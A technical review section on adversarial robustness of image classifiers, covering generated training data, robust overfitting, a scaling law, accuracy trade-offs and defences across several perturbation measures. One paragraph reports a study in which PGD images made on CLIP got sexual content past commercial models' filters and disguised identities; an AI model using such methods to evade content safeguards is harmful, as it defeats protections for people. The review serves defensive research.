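Most of the progress on CIFAR-10 came with training on more images than the 50,000 in the dataset. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues used an ordinary classifier to label 500,000 more photographs, then trained adversarially on both sets. Later work replaced the added photographs with images from diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. The table gives RobustBench's figures. A WideResNet-28-10 has 28 layers and is ten times the standard width.

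| Added training images | WideResNet | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary training | 28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| None, PGD training (2017) | 34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| None, TRADES (2019) | 34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Unlabelled photographs (2019) | 28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 1 million generated (2021) | 28-10 | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| 100 million generated (2021) | 28-10 | 87.50% | 63.38% |
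| 20 million generated (2023) | 28-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 50 million generated (2023) | 70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 300 million generated (2024) | 94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The two rows from 2023 come from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, by Wang, Pang and colleagues. Training on 20 million images from a newer diffusion model gave the same architecture almost four points more robust accuracy than training on 100 million older images, so image quality probably matters more than quantity. The training recipes also changed between rows, so not every difference is due to the data.

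Wu, Song and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and varied only the share of generated images in the training data. With CIFAR-10's own images alone, the network reached 77.16% accuracy on clean images and 56.85% against 40 steps of PGD. With nine generated images for every real one, those figures rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. Leaving out the real images lowered robust accuracy by only 0.2 points. The generator had learned from CIFAR-10, so it added no new photographs, but it produced far more variations than the network could memorise.

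Larger networks and longer training add less. In the same study, a transformer reached 71.31% robust accuracy under AutoAttack after 2,000 passes of training, each presumably covering 50,000 images, the size of the original training set. A larger transformer gained 0.9 points, and tripling the smaller one's training gained 1.2. After 10,000 passes, the larger one reached 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% clean accuracy. This robust accuracy is higher than the leaderboard's best score, but the researchers measured it themselves and RobustBench did not list it. They report a gain of 3.9 points because they compare it with an earlier record of 71.07%. The gain over the 73.71% in the table is 1.3 points.

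On ImageNet, the network and the training recipe account for most of the gain. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared 30 robust ImageNet networks, 29 of which used no additional training data. Croce and colleagues list an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2020 at 34.96% and Swin-L, a large transformer, at 59.56%. The effects of architecture and training are hard to separate here. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes training its large networks for 300 passes with stronger image augmentation, but its ResNet-101 on a shorter schedule.

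### Why robustness needs more examples

Adversarially trained networks can be almost perfectly robust on their training images and still fail on new ones, as Chen and colleagues' network with 50 permitted colours did. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) showed in a simple model that robustness can require many more training examples than clean accuracy does.

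Their model has two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, with centres at $\theta$ and $-\theta$. An image is its class's centre plus random noise:

$$x = y\theta + \sigma g$$

Here $g$ is standard normal noise, drawn separately for each of the $d$ pixel values. Suppose $d = 160{,}000$, every entry of $\theta$ is 1 or −1, and $\sigma = 12$. (Pixel values in this model need not lie between 0 and 1.) A single pixel value gives almost no information about the class, but all of them together identify it reliably.

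The learner multiplies each of $n$ training images by its label, averages the results and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier:

$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i = \theta + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\, z$$

The term with $z$, which is again standard normal noise, is the error in the weights. With one training image, each weight has a correct part of size 1 and an error that is typically about ten times larger. On a new image, these errors mostly cancel. The score for the correct label averages 160,000 with a standard deviation of about 58,000, so the classifier is right 99.7% of the time.

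An attacker who may change each value by 0.25 keeps the errors from cancelling by following the sign of every weight. This is the best attack, and it moves the score by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' sizes. The average size is 9.6, so the score moves by about 384,000 and nearly every image gets the wrong label. With four training images, 12% of images withstand the attack. With twelve, the average size shrinks to 2.9 and the attack moves the score by only 115,000, so 99.5% withstand it.

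Schmidt and colleagues proved that this gap exists for any learning algorithm, not just averaging. When the noise is just low enough for one example to give good clean accuracy, the number needed for robustness grows at least in proportion to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$. They also studied a data model in which pixels take only two values. In that model, a linear classifier still needs many examples, but a classifier that first thresholds its input can learn to be robust from one. This fits the success of binarisation on MNIST and its failure on photographs. Real images don't follow a simple Gaussian model, so the formula can't be used to calculate how many photographs a defender should collect. It does explain why more data helps robust accuracy so much when clean accuracy is already high.

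### Robust overfitting

Longer training can also make a network less robust when the dataset is small. Rice, Wong and Kolter (*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, 2020) found that robust accuracy on test images peaked shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate and then fell, while robust accuracy on training images kept rising. They called this robust overfitting. It is gradual, and the network stays robust on its training images, unlike in the catastrophic overfitting of one-step training.

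Early stopping at the peak worked. Other standard remedies, including stronger regularisation and data augmentation, did not do significantly better on their own. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match the gains of nearly all the recent improvements to adversarial training. The leaderboard is consistent with this. Their network, trained with plain PGD and stopped early, scores 53.42%, compared with 53.08% for TRADES, though their network is twice as wide.

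Large sets of generated images seem to remove most of the problem. Wu and colleagues used the final weights of each run, without early stopping, and robust accuracy still rose when they lengthened training from 2,000 to 6,000 passes. A defender with only a small dataset should still stop early.

### A fitted law and its ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far more data and larger networks could go. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. The quality of the images varied too. They measured it by the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when these match. Their fitted law for the loss, in which $N$ is the number of weights, $D$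 the number of training images and $F$ the FID, is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}.$$

The loss is that of TRADES, so it combines clean and attacked images. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second, but only better images lower the third. Bartoldson and colleagues convert the loss to robust accuracy with a straight line, $1.2575 - 0.7496L$. For their best generator, with an FID of 1.65, the law gives these predictions:

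| Weights | Images | Training compute | Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 316 million | 100 million | 1× | 0.061 + 0.109 + 0.561 | 71% |
| 3.16 billion | 1 billion | 100× | 0.035 + 0.064 + 0.561 | 76% |
| 31.6 billion | 10 billion | 10,000× | 0.020 + 0.038 + 0.561 | 79% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | – | 0 + 0 + 0.561 | 84% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited, FID of 0 | – | 0 + 0 + 0.480 | 90% |

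The first hundredfold increase in compute raises accuracy by five points, and the next by only three. These figures are for 40 steps of PGD, which gives accuracies about one point higher than AutoAttack. The ceiling also depends on the shape of the formula. A second formula, which fitted the poorest images better, has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which corresponds to a ceiling of 87% on the same straight line. Both ceilings are long extrapolations, so their exact values are much less certain than the fact that progress is slowing.

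The law indicated that the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a network of 79 million weights on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. They recommend increasing the network and the dataset at about the same rate when the generated images are good. A defender who needs a faster classifier can halve the recommended network size by using about 10% more training compute.

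Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a training step with the TRADES loss and ten steps of PGD takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Training their best network took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. They estimate that reaching human accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ operations even with unlimited perfect images, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time.

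### Attacked images that people misread

Part of the ceiling on robust accuracy may come from the test, because some changes of 8/255 alter a small photograph so much that its original label no longer fits. Three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the team's best network had misclassified. The team counted an image as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence, and found 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, so the attack had apparently produced a recognisable object of the wrong class.

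These 727 images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because a person would no longer give them their original labels. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. If people would have labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, very close to the highest ceiling the law predicts.

The match may be a coincidence. Three members of one research team are a small and unrepresentative sample. The attack also did not cause all their errors. Photographs of 32 by 32 pixels are often unclear, and the three misread more than a tenth of the same 2,629 images before the attack. Because the attack was designed for the network, the 90% figure does not estimate how well people would withstand one designed for them. Still, the study is good evidence that 100% is the wrong target on this benchmark. Unrecognisable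 images do not explain most of the remaining failures, however, since 1,902 of the 2,629 images were still recognisable.

### Whether robustness must cost clean accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that the loss of clean accuracy in adversarial training can be unavoidable, and constructed a distribution in which it is. In this distribution, the label $y$ is 1 or −1. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability 95% and $-y$ otherwise. Another $d$ features are weak, each normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

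With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the average of the weak features has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by up to $\varepsilon = 2\eta = 0.06$ can shift that mean to $-0.03y$, which reduces accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 is too small to turn 1 into −1.

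No classifier can combine near-perfect clean accuracy with high robust accuracy on this data. Once the attacker has shifted the weak features, an example with $y = 1$ looks exactly like a natural example with $y = -1$ whose strong feature happens to be misleading. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $\delta p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the strong feature matches the label. With $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has robust accuracy of at most 19%.

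The proof depends on the two classes coming within reach of each other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that the closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differed by about 0.21 in their most different pixel value, nearly seven times the usual budget of 0.031. An image changed by 0.031 therefore stays within 0.031 of its own class but at least 0.18 from any other. Labelling each image by its nearest class would be both accurate and robust on these images. Yang and colleagues concluded that the loss of accuracy comes from training methods, which either fail to make the network smooth enough or generalise poorly.

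Their argument shows that such a classifier exists, but finding it from a limited training set is a separate problem, as Schmidt and colleagues' model makes clear. A finite sample may also exaggerate the distance between classes, because with 3,072 values per image, even similar pictures tend to differ widely in at least one pixel. Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images suggest that about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test images do lie within 8/255 of a picture that people would label differently or could not label.

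Robustness can depend more on how the data are arranged than on how difficult the task is. Ding and colleagues compared two labelling rules for images with uniformly random pixel values, both of which allow perfect clean accuracy. If the label depends on whether the first value exceeds 0.5, an attacker can flip the labels of a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of the images, about 6% at 8/255. If it depends on whether the average of all the values exceeds 0.5, the fraction is at least $1 - 1/(4d\varepsilon^2)$, which is 92% for images the size of CIFAR-10's. Neither Tsipras and colleagues' construction nor Yang and colleagues' separation therefore settles the question for every dataset.

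Later results mostly support Yang and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, clean and robust accuracy have risen together as training data grew. Wu and colleagues varied $\beta$, the weight that TRADES gives to robustness. Lowering it from 6 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 93.07% to 95.21% and robust accuracy slightly, from 70.69% to 71.22%. With enough data, there was no trade-off between the two over that range. RobustBench also lists MixedNUTS, which combines an accurate network with a robust one, at 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy.

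In practice, adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scores 64.02% on clean ImageNet images, 12.5 points less than an ordinary one. *VanillaBench* compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or similar architecture and also found a substantial loss. Its CIFAR-10 networks reach at most 64% robust accuracy, so it apparently left out the most robust ones, for which the loss may be smaller. Even the best robust CIFAR-10 networks fall short of the nearly 100% clean accuracy that ordinary training can reach.

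Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on images that are hard to see but haven't been attacked. Croce and colleagues tested three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog, and the networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network. Adversarial training improves average accuracy across the benchmark's noise, blur and weather conditions, but defenders who use outdoor cameras should test the conditions those cameras will meet.

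### Training at larger scale

On ImageNet, a much larger training set has raised robust accuracy well above that of the downloadable networks. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained ViT-g, a vision transformer with about a billion weights, on DataComp-1B, which contains more than a billion captioned web images. They report a gain of 11.4 points over the previous $L_\infty$ record under AutoAttack. If that record was Swin-L's 59.56%, the new score is about 71%. The gain required a dataset about a thousand times the size of ImageNet and attacking the images throughout training.

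Smaller images keep the computation manageable. Wu and colleagues trained their larger transformer on a TPU v4-256, a cluster of Google's AI processors, at 3.18 steps per second with 1,024 images per step. At that speed, the 10,000 passes through 50,000 images that produced their 74.97% take about 43 hours. The smaller transformer reached 71.31% in less than three hours, so a laboratory with access to such a cluster can come close to the CIFAR-10 record in an afternoon.

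Researchers have also applied adversarial training to vision-language models, which connect images with text. Earlier work usually fine-tuned CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, briefly on adversarial examples. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) instead trained a CLIP-style model adversarially from the start on web-scale data, then continued adversarial training while teaching a language model to answer questions about images. It reports about 20% higher robustness on ImageNet than the best earlier models of this type, and similar gains in answering questions.

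Deployed commercial models remain vulnerable to adversarial examples despite adversarial training's gains on benchmarks. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary PGD against public CLIP models and submitted the resulting images to commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to disguise a person's identity or get sexual content past a filter, they succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the task. These rates are weak evidence about adversarial training itself, because the developers' training methods are not public.

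## Attacks the defence was not built for

Most of the robust accuracies reported so far were measured against an attacker who changes every pixel slightly, within an $L_\infty$ budget. A real attacker may instead change a few pixels completely, rotate the image or cover part of it. Binarisation and adversarial training protect much less against such changes, and on some measures they leave a network weaker than an undefended one. A defender can train against several kinds of change at once, but this usually lowers accuracy against the small $L_\infty$ changes and covers only the kinds the defender thought of.

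### Both defences under three measures

Schott and colleagues compared the two defences on MNIST under $L_\infty$, $L_2$ and $L_0$ attacks. They used the network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained for $L_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3, and trained their own network with input pixels binarised at a threshold of 0.5. Each cell gives accuracy under attack, followed by the median size of the smallest change that fooled the network.

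| Classifier | Clean | $L_\infty$, 0.3 | $L_2$, 1.5 | $L_0$, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0% (0.08) | 8% (1.1) | 19% (9) |
| Binarised network | 98.5% | 64% (0.34) | 3% (0.9) | 38% (11) |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 88% (0.34) | 35% (1.4) | 0% (4) |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 22% (0.19) | 53% (1.5) | 34% (10) |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 8% (0.23) | 80% (2.3) | 78% (22) |
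| The same, binarised | 99.0% | 77% (0.44) | 39% (1.3) | 82% (36) |

Nearest neighbour gives each digit the label of the most similar training image. Analysis by synthesis is Schott and colleagues' own design, described below.

At an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3, the adversarially trained network is 24 percentage points more accurate than the binarised one, but the median change needed to fool either network is 0.34. Its lead therefore depends on testing at the budget it was trained on, which agrees with Eykholt and colleagues' finding that its accuracy collapses at 0.35. Under $L_2$, the binarised network does slightly worse than the ordinary one. Under $L_0$, the adversarially trained network is the weakest of all, and changing four pixels is usually enough to fool it. Even turning random pixels black or white fools it after a median of 13.5 pixels, compared with 44 for the ordinary network.

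Schott and colleagues ran many attacks and counted a digit as lost if any of them succeeded. They used four kinds:

- Gradient attacks included FGSM, PGD and a version of PGD with momentum. For the binarised networks, they passed the gradient through the threshold unchanged, as in BPDA.
- Estimated-gradient attacks ran the same methods on slopes measured by changing each pixel slightly and recording how the output moved.
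- Transfer attacks used changes computed on a substitute network and searched for the smallest version that fooled the target.
- Decision-based attacks used only the label. The Pointwise Attack, which they introduced, adds black and white specks until the label changes. It then restores pixels one at a time wherever the label stays wrong, until no more can be restored.

Testing with a variety of attacks mattered most for the adversarially trained network. Under $L_2$, PGD left it with 88% accuracy, whereas the decision-based Boundary Attack left it with 37%. The thresholds in the network's first layer mask the gradient that PGD follows. Mądry and colleagues' test had put the median $L_2$ change needed to fool the network above 5, more than three times the 1.4 that the Boundary Attack needed.

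Testing with more attacks also lowered the binarised network's $L_\infty$ accuracy. The strongest single attack reduced it to 67%, and all of them together reduced it to 64%, compared with the roughly 75% that Eykholt and colleagues reported for a similar network. The networks may differ, but a defender should now plan on 64%.

### What each budget buys

To flip a pixel in front of a threshold, an attacker only has to move it to 0.5. Any further change is wasted. Schott and colleagues used this to shrink their successful attacks, resetting every pixel either to its original value or to 0.5. The cost of flipping a set of pixels under $L_2$ is therefore

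$$\sqrt{\sum_i |x_i - 0.5|^2}.$$

Moving a pure black pixel to the threshold of 0.5 adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the sum of squared changes. A budget of 1.5 allows a sum of 1.5² = 2.25, which is enough to move nine such pixels. A pixel at 0.4 adds only 0.01, so the same budget could move 225 of those if a digit had that many.

A typical MNIST digit has about 78 pixels with values spread fairly evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. An attacker who starts with the pixels closest to the threshold can flip about 64 of them within an $L_2$ budget of 1.5. An $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3 allows about 59 flips, so the two budgets are nearly equal in strength against thresholding.

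Without a threshold they are very different. An $L_\infty$ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can move the score of the earlier linear classifier by up to 2.35, while an $L_2$ attacker with a budget of 1.5 can move it by

$$1.5 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.42.$$

After thresholding, 59 flips move the score by 0.59 and 64 flips move it by 0.64. Thresholding therefore cuts the $L_\infty$ attacker's effect to a quarter but increases the $L_2$ attacker's by about half. These figures are upper limits, because some flips would push the score the wrong way and pure black or white pixels can move in only one direction. They still fit the measured results, in which thresholding raises accuracy under the $L_\infty$ attack from 0% to 64% and lowers it under the $L_2$ attack from 8% to 3%.

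An $L_0$ attacker may set 12 pixels to any value. Thresholding does not remove a change from fully black to fully white, so the threshold itself gives no protection. The rise from 19% to 38% presumably comes from training the network on binary images.

During adversarial training, no pixel was changed by more than 0.3. The network's first layer learned to filter out changes of that size, but nothing in training penalised a strong response to larger ones. This probably explains why changing so few pixels is enough to fool the network.

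### Comparing a digit with what each class can produce

For analysis by synthesis, Schott and colleagues trained ten generators, one for each digit. To classify an image, the program searches each generator's outputs for the one that best matches the image, then picks the digit whose generator gives the best match. Because the match depends on the distance between the image and the output, a small $L_2$ change to the image can alter it only a little.

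The design did well against $L_2$ and $L_0$ attacks, but its accuracy under $L_\infty$ attacks was only 8%. Adding a threshold at test time raised that to 77% but lowered $L_2$ accuracy from 80% to 39%. The same trade-off appears in two very different classifiers, which suggests that the threshold causes it.

Schott and colleagues also built an attack for this design. The attack moves the image step by step towards the best match from another class. They acknowledged that their model might have had an unfair advantage in the other tests because its search through the generators provides no ordinary gradient.

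The search also takes a lot of computation, because for every image it tests 8,000 starting points per class and then takes 50 gradient steps from the best one. A preliminary version for CIFAR-10 classified only 54% of clean photographs correctly, so the design is of little use for defending photograph classifiers.

### Photographs under other measures

On photographs, robustness carries over better between some measures of a change's size than between others. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, attacked 30 published networks under four measures. The one new to this report is $L_1$, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, $\sum_i |\delta_i|$. On CIFAR-10, an $L_1$ budget of 12 lets an attacker change 12 of the 3,072 values completely, or all of them by about 1/255.

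The table shows five of their CIFAR-10 networks, each tested on 1,000 images. Every cell gives the lower of two results, one from AutoAttack and one from Scionis and colleagues' own set of attacks.

| Measure used in training | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | $L_2$, 0.5 | $L_1$, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | 67.8% | 70.3% | 10.4% |
| $L_2$ | 44.0% | 77.1% | 43.1% |
| $L_1$ | 35.5% | 62.2% | 51.7% |
| $L_0$ | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.2% |
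| $L_\infty$, $L_2$ and $L_1$ together | 35.5% | 58.9% | 40.3% |

The $L_\infty$-trained network resists $L_2$ changes well because this $L_2$ budget is small. A change of $L_2$ length 0.5, spread evenly over all 3,072 values, alters each by 0.009, well below the $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031. An $L_1$ attacker can concentrate the change on far fewer values. A total change of 12 spread evenly over 100 values alters each by 0.12, about four times the $L_\infty$ budget, and has an $L_2$ length of 1.2.

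Training on $L_2$ gave the most even results of the five. A network's accuracy against an attacker who may choose any of the three measures can't exceed the lowest figure in its row, which is 43.1% for the $L_2$-trained network and 10.4% for the $L_\infty$-trained one. A defender who doesn't know how an attacker will spread the change should therefore consider $L_2$ training, even though it scores about 24 points lower on the usual $L_\infty$ benchmark.

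The ten ImageNet networks in the study were all trained against $L_\infty$ attacks, but their robustness varied widely. One of the strongest kept 53.8% accuracy at an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255, 27.4% at an $L_2$ budget of 3.0 and 35.7% at an $L_1$ budget of 40. Another kept 29.5% under $L_\infty$ but only 1.0% under $L_2$ and 1.7% under $L_1$. Testing only under $L_\infty$ would have missed how little protection the second network gave against the other two attacks.

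Rankings also depend on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the $L_2$ budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places. The network trained on three measures trails the $L_\infty$-trained one by 11 points at an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 but overtakes it at larger budgets. Their own attacks all follow gradients, so any network that masks its gradients could be weaker than these figures indicate.

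### Fog, snow and warping

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested networks on attacks that their designers had not trained them to resist. They used 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and six kinds of change:

- fog, whose pattern the attacker adjusts to hide the most useful parts of the image
- snow, with the brightness and direction of the flakes under the attacker's control
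- Gabor noise, a pattern of fine stripes
- changes to the image's JPEG-compressed form, which look different from ordinary pixel changes
- elastic warping, which moves pixels small distances along a smooth field
- $L_1$ changes

Optimised weather effects were far more harmful than randomly chosen ones. Light snow with optimised flakes caused more mistakes than heavy random snow.

An attack's strength depends on its settings, so Kang and colleagues scored each network relative to what adversarial training can achieve. They added up its accuracy at six strengths of an attack and divided the total by the sum of the best accuracies that networks trained on that attack had reached. A score of 50 means the network's total was half that sum. The last column averages the scores for the six unforeseen attacks. All budgets are on the 0 to 1 scale.

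| Training | Clean | $L_\infty$ score | $L_2$ score | Mean unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| $L_\infty$, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| $L_2$, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| $L_\infty$, 16/255, and $L_2$, 18.8 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

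Adversarial training helps against attacks it did not include. Going from ordinary training to $L_\infty$ training at 4/255 triples the unforeseen score and lowers clean accuracy by less than three points. Raising the training budget further, from 4/255 to 32/255, increases the $L_\infty$ score from 72.1 to 88.1 but reduces the unforeseen score from 42.3 to 31.8. A defender who tested only with $L_\infty$ attacks would therefore have chosen one of the networks that do worse against unforeseen attacks.

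$L_2$ training again did best among the single measures. It improved the result for every unforeseen attack except fog, so it would do little to help an outdoor camera cope with fog. Training on $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ together doubled the computation for a gain of 0.2. Other combinations were worse. Adding $L_\infty$ to $L_1$ training did worse than $L_1$ training alone, and joint training on $L_\infty$ and warping never matched training on moderate warping.

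AugMix, which blends random alterations of each training image, gives some protection without adversarial training. It raised an ordinary ResNet-50's score on the unforeseen attacks from 13.2 to 23.2. The fog score rose from 15.8 to 28.6 and the snow score from 11.9 to 24.7, while the JPEG score stayed at 1.8. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.2% to 95.1%. AugMix adds little overhead and suits a defender who mainly fears bad weather or mild tampering, but it leaves the network far weaker than $L_2$ training does.

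### Patches, printed objects and colour

A patch attacker changes only one region of the image, but by as much as necessary. A patch covering 5% of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph contains about 7,500 pixel values. Changing each by 0.5 gives a perturbation with an $L_2$ length of about 43, roughly 14 times the $L_2$ budget of 3.0 used on ImageNet. Its $L_\infty$ size is about 32 times the usual 4/255. Robust accuracy within those budgets is therefore almost no evidence of robustness to patches.

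Researchers have put adversarial changes on real objects, including patches on stop signs and patterned eyeglass frames that fool face recognition. Kang and colleagues left these attacks out of their test because each needs a physical object and suits only one type of image. Attackers face the same limits and have to prepare a separate object for each target, but this is little reassurance to someone protecting a face-recognition lock.

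Printed attacks can be designed to work across changes in distance and viewing angle, so a defender should not count on the camera to remove them. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) recount in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* that some researchers thought such changes would make printed attacks harmless, until others designed attacks that withstood them.

People notice some colour shifts much less than others of the same numerical size. An attacker who measures changes by how different the colours look can therefore change pixel values more without drawing attention. Adversarial training with an ordinary $L_2$ budget may not include changes that large.

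### Why one network may not resist every change

The constructed data of Tsipras and colleagues, described in the previous section, shows how two kinds of robustness can conflict. An $L_\infty$ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can reverse the average of the 10,000 weak features but can't flip the one strong feature. An $L_1$ attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature, but spreading that budget over the weak ones moves their average by only 0.0002.

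*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* proves that no classifier can resist both attacks on this data. Averaged over the two attacks, any classifier is wrong at least half the time, so it does no better than one that always gives the same label.

1. Take examples with label 1 and let the $L_\infty$ attacker reverse their weak features. The strong feature is still usually 1, and the weak ones now average −0.03.
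2. Take examples with label −1 and let the $L_1$ attacker flip their strong feature. It is now usually 1, and the weak features still average −0.03.
3. The two groups look exactly alike but have opposite labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.

Defending against rotations and shifts conflicts with defending against $L_\infty$ changes in a similar way. Suppose the features form a grid, as pixels do. A shift of up to three pixels in each direction can move the strong feature to any of 49 places, which hides it among the weak ones. If a classifier ignores all 49 places, it depends on weak features that an $L_\infty$ attacker controls.

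Real images are far more complicated than this, so the proof does not show that the conflict is unavoidable in practice. Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 found a milder conflict. Networks trained on several kinds of change usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained on one kind. This was true both for combinations of pixel measures and for $L_\infty$ changes combined with rotations and shifts.

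An attacker may also combine rotations with pixel changes, for instance by using half the allowed amount of each. Combining them proved stronger than choosing whichever worked better alone, so a network that passes separate tests for rotation and for $L_\infty$ changes may still fail when they occur together. Mixing $L_\infty$ with $L_1$ changes on CIFAR-10 gave no such advantage.

### Training on several measures at once

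The simplest way to train on several measures is to attack each image once per measure. The defender then trains either on all the resulting images or only on the one with the highest loss. With three measures, both versions need about three times the attack computation of ordinary PGD training.

Maini and colleagues combined the measures within a single attack instead. One step goes as follows.

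1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Make three candidate images, each with a step suited to one measure. The $L_\infty$ step moves every pixel value by the same amount, the $L_2$ step follows the gradient, and the $L_1$ step moves only a few values with large gradients.
3. Bring each candidate back within its own budget.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest loss and start the next step from it.

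They tested the method on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with ten restarts. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every attack.

| Training | Clean | $L_\infty$, 0.03 | $L_2$, 0.5 | $L_1$, 12 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| $L_2$ only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Highest-loss image | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
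| All three images | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Combined steps | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The combined method is about two points less accurate than $L_\infty$ training on clean images and three points less accurate under $L_\infty$ attacks, but it raises accuracy against all attacks from 15.6% to 47.0%. If the figures are right, this is a good trade-off for anyone unsure how an attacker will act.

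These figures are probably too high. Scionis and colleagues re-tested a network from this work in 2026 and measured 35.5% accuracy under $L_\infty$, so its accuracy against all three measures can't be higher than that. Their $L_\infty$ budget was 0.031 instead of 0.03, too small a difference to explain a gap of more than 11 points. They may have tested a different version of the network, but stronger attacks more likely explain the gap. In the same comparison, the network trained only on $L_2$ did better on all three measures. Both are ResNet-18 networks, so the training recipe or data must have mattered more than the number of measures used in training.

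On MNIST, training on three measures reduces accuracy on the original measure much more. Maini and colleagues used budgets of 0.3 for $L_\infty$, 2.0 for $L_2$ and 10 for $L_1$. Their combined method had accuracies of 62.7%, 67.9% and 65.0% respectively, and 58.4% against all attacks. An $L_\infty$-trained network had 90.3% accuracy under $L_\infty$ but 3.7% against all attacks, so training on all three measures lowered $L_\infty$ accuracy by about 28 points.

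Gradient masking makes training on MNIST especially unreliable. Networks trained by the two simpler methods often did well against gradient attacks but failed against the Pointwise Attack. They had learned first-layer thresholds like those of the $L_\infty$-trained network. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* found the same problem, and accuracy fell to 52% once gradient-free attacks were included. Training on the highest-loss image gave more than 40% robust accuracy in only a tenth of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried. The combined method exceeded 50% in about 40% of its runs, so even a defender who uses it should train several networks and test each with gradient-free attacks.

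### Measuring change as people see it

Adding more measures of pixel change to training doesn't solve a problem they all share, which is that a change that should alter the label can measure smaller than one that is nearly invisible. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* gives the example of an ImageNet photograph labelled as a tennis ball. One change with an $L_2$ length of 24.3 is nearly invisible. Another, with a length of 23.2, removes the ball and leaves a strawberry. Any $L_2$ budget that allows the first change also allows the second.

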